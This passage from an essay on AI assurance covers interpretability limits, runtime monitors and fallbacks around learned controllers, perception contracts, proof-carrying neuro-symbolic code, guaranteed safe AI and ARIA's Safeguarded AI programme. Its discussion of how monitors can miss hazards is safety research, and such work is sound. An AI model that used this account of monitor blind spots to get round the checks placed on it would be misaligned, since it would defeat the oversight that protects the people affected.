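The Rashomon argument depends on many different kinds of model being about equally accurate. This is often true for tabular data, where short lists of rules can compete with neural networks. On photographs, deep networks beat older methods by a wide margin, so nearly all the known accurate models are deep networks. Training from a different random start produces another accurate network, but having many slightly different networks that are all hard to read does not make it likely that a readable one exists. If accurate vision requires a huge number of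 rules of thumb, an accurate short model may not exist.

Rudin makes a more modest claim about images than about tabular data. She argues that developers can build *some* forms of interpretability into an image classifier without losing accuracy. The prototype, concept and B-cos networks largely support this, losing a few percentage points at most. But none of them makes the perception itself readable, which is the part of a pedestrian detector that engineers most need to check.

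Rudin's argument is even harder to extend to general models. She defines interpretability separately for each field, using the kinds of explanation that experts there already give. A model that writes code, summarises contracts and interprets scans works across several fields, so no single field's definition covers it. The extra computation is also a bigger obstacle, since needing 100 times as much would put a developer far behind its competitors. Gao and colleagues think models with sparse weights are unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary models.

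Even if somebody paid for such a model, reading it would take a great deal of work. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand. At that rate, a million circuits would take one person more than 4,000 years. This is Muehlhauser's worry about 100,000 rules on a larger scale. Gao and colleagues hope that AI tools can do most of this work, but they acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

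The team therefore sees sparse models mainly as a way to study ordinary ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the lead author calls the need for special training a downside, which the team accepts because the training produces such clean circuits. The team trains a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activations from one model to the other.

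In a first test, the team found the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, switched it from double to single, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The team would like to try this on narrow but important behaviours such as deception. But each bridge is a form of sparse autoencoder, so researchers would have to check that the translation doesn't lose anything important.

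## Can a safe system be built around a perception network that has not been verified?

Nobody can yet interpret the perception network in a car or prove that it recognises pedestrians. Engineers deal with a pump that might break by installing an alarm and a second pump, without proving that the first will never fail. They can treat a perception network the same way, leaving it opaque and proving something about the parts around it.

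Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend trusting learned parts as little as possible and basing the case for safety on simpler parts that people understand almost completely. They accept that this is difficult for a system that relies on perception, because a simple part usually can't check whether the network has described the road correctly.

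### A guard and a fallback

In the basic design, a learned controller proposes an action, a runtime monitor (also called a guard) checks it, and a simple fallback takes over if the check fails. Engineers write the monitor and the fallback as ordinary code and verify them.

For example, suppose a drone must stay inside a fixed area. It flies at 20 metres per second and needs up to 60 metres to turn back. The monitor checks its position every half second, during which it can travel 10 metres, and its conventional navigation system may be wrong by 5 metres. The monitor therefore switches to the fallback when the measured distance to the boundary drops below

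60 + 10 + 5 = 75 metres

If the measured distance is 75 metres or more, the true distance is at least 70. At the next check the drone is still at least 60 metres from the boundary, so it has room to turn. The same reasoning applies at every check, so the drone stays inside the area whatever the learned controller does, as long as the navigation system and the fallback meet their specifications. An industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses this kind of design.

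A car's monitor could check each planned movement against the positions of other road users in much the same way. But those positions come from the perception network. If the network misses a pedestrian, a path that would hit her will pass the check.

Engineers can sometimes change the task so that the monitor doesn't need learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a shuttle bus that runs on its own track instead of sharing a road. Otherwise, the monitor can use a simpler picture of the road, as automatic emergency braking does. This helps with some hazards, but many of the 37 categories in a US study of 5.9 million crashes by human drivers are not forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. A more sensitive monitor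 would catch more hazards but also brake for more false alarms, which is why Uber had delayed braking in the car that crashed in Tempe.

In a nuclear power station, one system runs the plant, another intervenes if conditions approach a limit, and a third, built to the highest standard, shuts the plant down. A car could similarly have a learned driving system, a separate learned safety system and a conventional emergency brake. The learned safety system would be useful even if nobody could prove much about it, because it would make abrupt emergency stops rarer.

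### Five missed frames

It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of such layers, but as with combined safeguards for language models, this works only if their failures are independent. The same multiplication can make a mediocre detector look extremely safe. If it misses a pedestrian in 1 percent of frames, independently each time, the chance of five misses in a row is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

But low sun or an unusual posture persists from one frame to the next. If every miss has a cause that affects all five frames, the chance of five misses is the same as the chance of one, 10⁻². Even if only one miss in ten has such a lasting cause, the chance is still about 10⁻³, ten million times the figure for independent errors.

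Adding a second detector with a different design and different training images should help. Bloomfield and Rushby think such combinations are generally more reliable than single systems, but see no feasible way to show by how much, because some scenes are hard for any detector. For example, in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a Cruise self-driving car, which then dragged the victim for several yards. Two independently built detectors could easily both lack training images of anything similar. If both detectors also feed a single description of the road, every part of the system that relies on that description will miss any pedestrian it leaves out.

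### Three billion hours

Whether a company could establish a car's safety by testing the complete car depends partly on how safe the car must be. Commercial aircraft have to keep catastrophic failures below about one per billion hours. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, or about 250 per billion hours at an average of 25 miles per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the public will expect self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than that. This would mean 2.5 to 0.25 fatal accidents per billion hours, about the same as the standard for aircraft.

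If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of *T* hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5 percent when λ = 10⁻⁹:

T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

A single car would have to drive for about 340,000 years without a failure, or 1,000 cars for 340 years. Strictly, the count restarts whenever engineers retrain the network.

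Aircraft makers avoid this problem because they can explain why each critical part works, so they are fairly confident before testing that it has no dangerous faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, *n* hours without a failure give only about even odds of another *n* if the tester knows nothing else about the system, but make another 10*n* likely if the tester was already 95 percent confident that it has no faults. A maker with that confidence can therefore use 10,000 hours of tests to support the first 100,000 hours of service, and the first year's experience to support the next. Makers of perception networks can't do the same because nobody understands these networks well enough to have that confidence before testing.

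### A contract for the camera

Engineers can also prove that a system is safe for any perception error up to a certain size. A perception contract states this limit, and the proof assumes that the network's errors stay within it.

Imagine a drone in a corridor, *y* metres from the centre line. At each step its camera gives a reading of *y* + *e*, where *e* is the error, and the controller moves the drone back by half the reading:

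new y = y − ½(y + e) = ½y − ½e

Suppose the contract limits *e* to 1 metre in either direction. If the drone starts within 1 metre of the line, its new distance is at most ½ + ½ = 1 metre, so it always stays within 1 metre. The proof holds for any network that meets the contract. But a single reading that is wrong by 3 metres could put the drone 2 metres from the line.

Few studies of complete control systems deal directly with camera images, as Luo and Liu point out. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does, using a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends at an angle of 3 degrees and a speed of 10 metres per second. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and conventional software uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation.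 The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. The perception software is real code, and Li and colleagues consider it far too complex for existing verifiers.

They therefore estimated the contract from data. For each true position, it specifies a central value for the readings and a radius around that value. They wanted at least 90 percent of readings to fall within the radius. The number of samples they needed was

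n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here *ε* is the allowed gap between the measured share and the true one, and *δ* is the accepted chance of a larger gap. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, *n* is about 34,500, and they used 40,000.

Software then calculated every position the aircraft could reach if its readings fell anywhere within the contract. Some of these positions were outside the boxes, so the algorithm divided the starting positions into smaller groups, dropped lighting conditions in which perception was poor, estimated a new contract, and repeated the calculation. After 12 rounds, every reachable position was inside the boxes.

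The search also identified conditions in which the aircraft should not fly using the system. Perception was poor in dim light, as expected, but also in some nearly normal light, where sun glare hid the points on the runway. The aircraft left the boxes in 8 of 10 simulated landings under the excluded conditions.

Even in the remaining conditions, only 92.4 percent of the sampled readings met the contract, and the proof requires all of them to. Li and colleagues could have chosen a larger radius to cover more readings, but the aircraft might then have been able to reach positions outside the boxes, and the proof would have failed.

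They also simulated 30 landings under the permitted conditions, with about 1,000 readings in each. This time 98.6 percent of readings met the contract, so about 14 per landing did not. All 30 landings stayed inside the boxes, although one passed through positions that the calculation had treated as unreachable. From 30 successes alone, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 1 landing in 10 would fail. In a second case, a drone flying through a series of gates, 72.4 percent of the sampled readings met the contract.

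The contract is still useful because it gives testers a precise requirement for the perception software, which otherwise has none. But the measured percentages apply only if real flights resemble the samples. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) came closer to real conditions by landing a real quadcopter on a pad. An inverse perception contract maps a reading to the true positions that could have produced it, which a monitor needs during a flight.

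### Programs that carry their proofs

A proof about a whole system has to connect the network to ordinary software, and engineers usually analyse the two with different tools. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, proposes languages in which a program that combines the two also contains the proof that it is safe. The proof has three steps:

1. The trained network has a certain numerical property.
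2. Any network with this property behaves acceptably in real units, such as metres.
3. Any component that behaves this way keeps the whole system safe.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, give a complete example. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. Its sensor measures the distance from the centre of the road with an error of at most 0.25 metres, and the wind changes by at most 1 unit per step. A small network receives the current reading *s* and the previous reading *r*, and outputs a change *c* in the car's sideways speed. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network must satisfy

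|c + 2s − r| < 1.25

A short calculation shows why this is enough. If neither the controller nor the wind changed anything, the car would repeat its last sideways movement, so its next position would be twice its current position minus its previous one. Using readings instead of true positions adds an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres. The wind adds at most 1 metre. The car's next distance from the centre is therefore less than

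1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres

which is where the road ends.

The network takes readings rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the verifier has to work with conditions such as 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75. Few people would recognise this as a statement about a road, and an engineer writing it by hand could easily make a mistake. With the Vehicle tool, the engineer writes the requirement once, in metres, and the tool translates it for training, for the network verifier and for the program that checks the rest of the proof.

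The verified network in this example is a controller with two inputs, and the proof assumes the sensor's accuracy. If a camera and a perception network supplied the position instead, with errors of up to half a metre, the limit would become 1.25 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.75 metres and the proof would fail.

Komendantskaya also discusses errors in verifiers. Researchers have built a small program that checks the proofs produced by one verifier, Marabou, and have proved that the checker is correct. Engineers then don't have to trust the much larger verifier, although they must still trust the sensor. Platzer (2024), in *Intersymbolic AI*, illustrates this division with an inference. If rain always makes the road wet and the road is not wet, then it is not raining. The logic is certain, but he would use a neural network to judge from a photograph whether the road is wet.

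### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to use this approach for AI systems far more capable than a lane-keeping controller. Their proposal has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not

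For a self-driving car, the specification could limit the probability of hitting someone, which is closer to what people want than a guarantee about labels. The AI itself can remain uninterpretable. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the change they want to the history of bridge building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell to less than 0.4 percent per decade as engineers understood the theory better.

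They rank ways of building each component by how much safety it would provide. For world models, the scale runs from having none, through black-box simulators and models that experts have fully checked, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. One of the middle options for specifications is a logical formula that uses neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states. If "pedestrian" were one of those concepts, the specification itself would contain an unverified perception network.

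An obvious objection is that the physical world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a property proved for those steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A car that makes ten decisions per second makes 36,000 in an hour. If *ε* is one in a million, the guarantee for one hour is only about 96.5 percent. A rate of one failure per billion hours would require an *ε* of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A guarantee that includes uncertainty is more realistic, but it may be too weak to use.

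They also argue that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could check them. An AI also only needs to predict the results of the plan it chooses, while a verifier has to consider everything that might go wrong.

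Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write models down, even if they turn out to be too inaccurate to support a strong guarantee.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest allowing each person a range of possible actions and proving that the system is safe for all of them. The cost of this caution is easy to see on a street. Someone standing a metre from a car's path could step into it within half a second. If the model allows everyone to do this, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared must be able to stop within the distance it would otherwise cover in that half second:

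v² / (2 × 7) ≤ 0.5v

Even if the vehicle reacts instantly, it can't pass anyone on the pavement at more than 7 metres per second (about 25 kilometres per hour).

A world model also needs information about the current state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even perfect physics would not show that a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. A car similarly needs pedestrians' current positions to predict where they will go, and it gets these from perception. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites early results in learning simplified models with measurable error, but it still describes the formal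 analysis of learned world models as a vision.

### The British programme changes direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. One part, Technical Area 2 (TA2), was to develop the machine learning for a general-purpose system. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, its main phase would have run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. DevelopmentAid's grant listing, *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), gives a budget of £18 million for a single team.

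ARIA stopped the selection in 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that frontier models were improving so quickly that it expected them to acquire many of the necessary capabilities without a dedicated team. The programme had already been more likely than not to choose no team.

The programme continues with a narrower focus. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann describes a broader set of tools for mathematical proof and a revised plan to apply them to cybersecurity. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. An earlier ARIA update also named microelectronics as a likely early application.

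ARIA said it made the change because of progress in AI, so the change is not evidence that guaranteed safe AI is impossible. But the new applications are much better suited to proof. Engineers can write down exactly what software or a chip should do, and the program or circuit design they verify is already a formal object. For a street full of pedestrians, they have neither an exact specification nor a ready-made formal object to verify.

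### What authorities accept

Authorities already allow some uses of learned perception without a proof that it is correct, but in aviation they restrict its role. EASA's concept paper and the SAE and EUROCAE draft both exclude learned perception from the most critical functions for now. This would probably rule out a camera system that landed a passenger aircraft with no independent protection.

Car makers work with two main safety standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics. ISO 21448, as the National Academies explain, covers systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities. A detector that has never learned to recognise wheelchair users would be an example. Under ISO 21448, developers have to look for such situations and reduce the risk to a tolerable level, but what counts as tolerable is partly a social decision.

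In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. A federal rule finalised in 2024 set a deadline of September 2029 for fitting automatic emergency braking to all new passenger cars and light trucks. The rule requires tests of how the car brakes, but no proof about the network that detects the obstacle. Much of the scrutiny of learned perception comes once cars are on the road, as in the investigation of Tesla's cameras. Cruise lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after its car dragged the pedestrian, although Bloomfield and Rushby think the company's poor initial response probably contributed to the decision.
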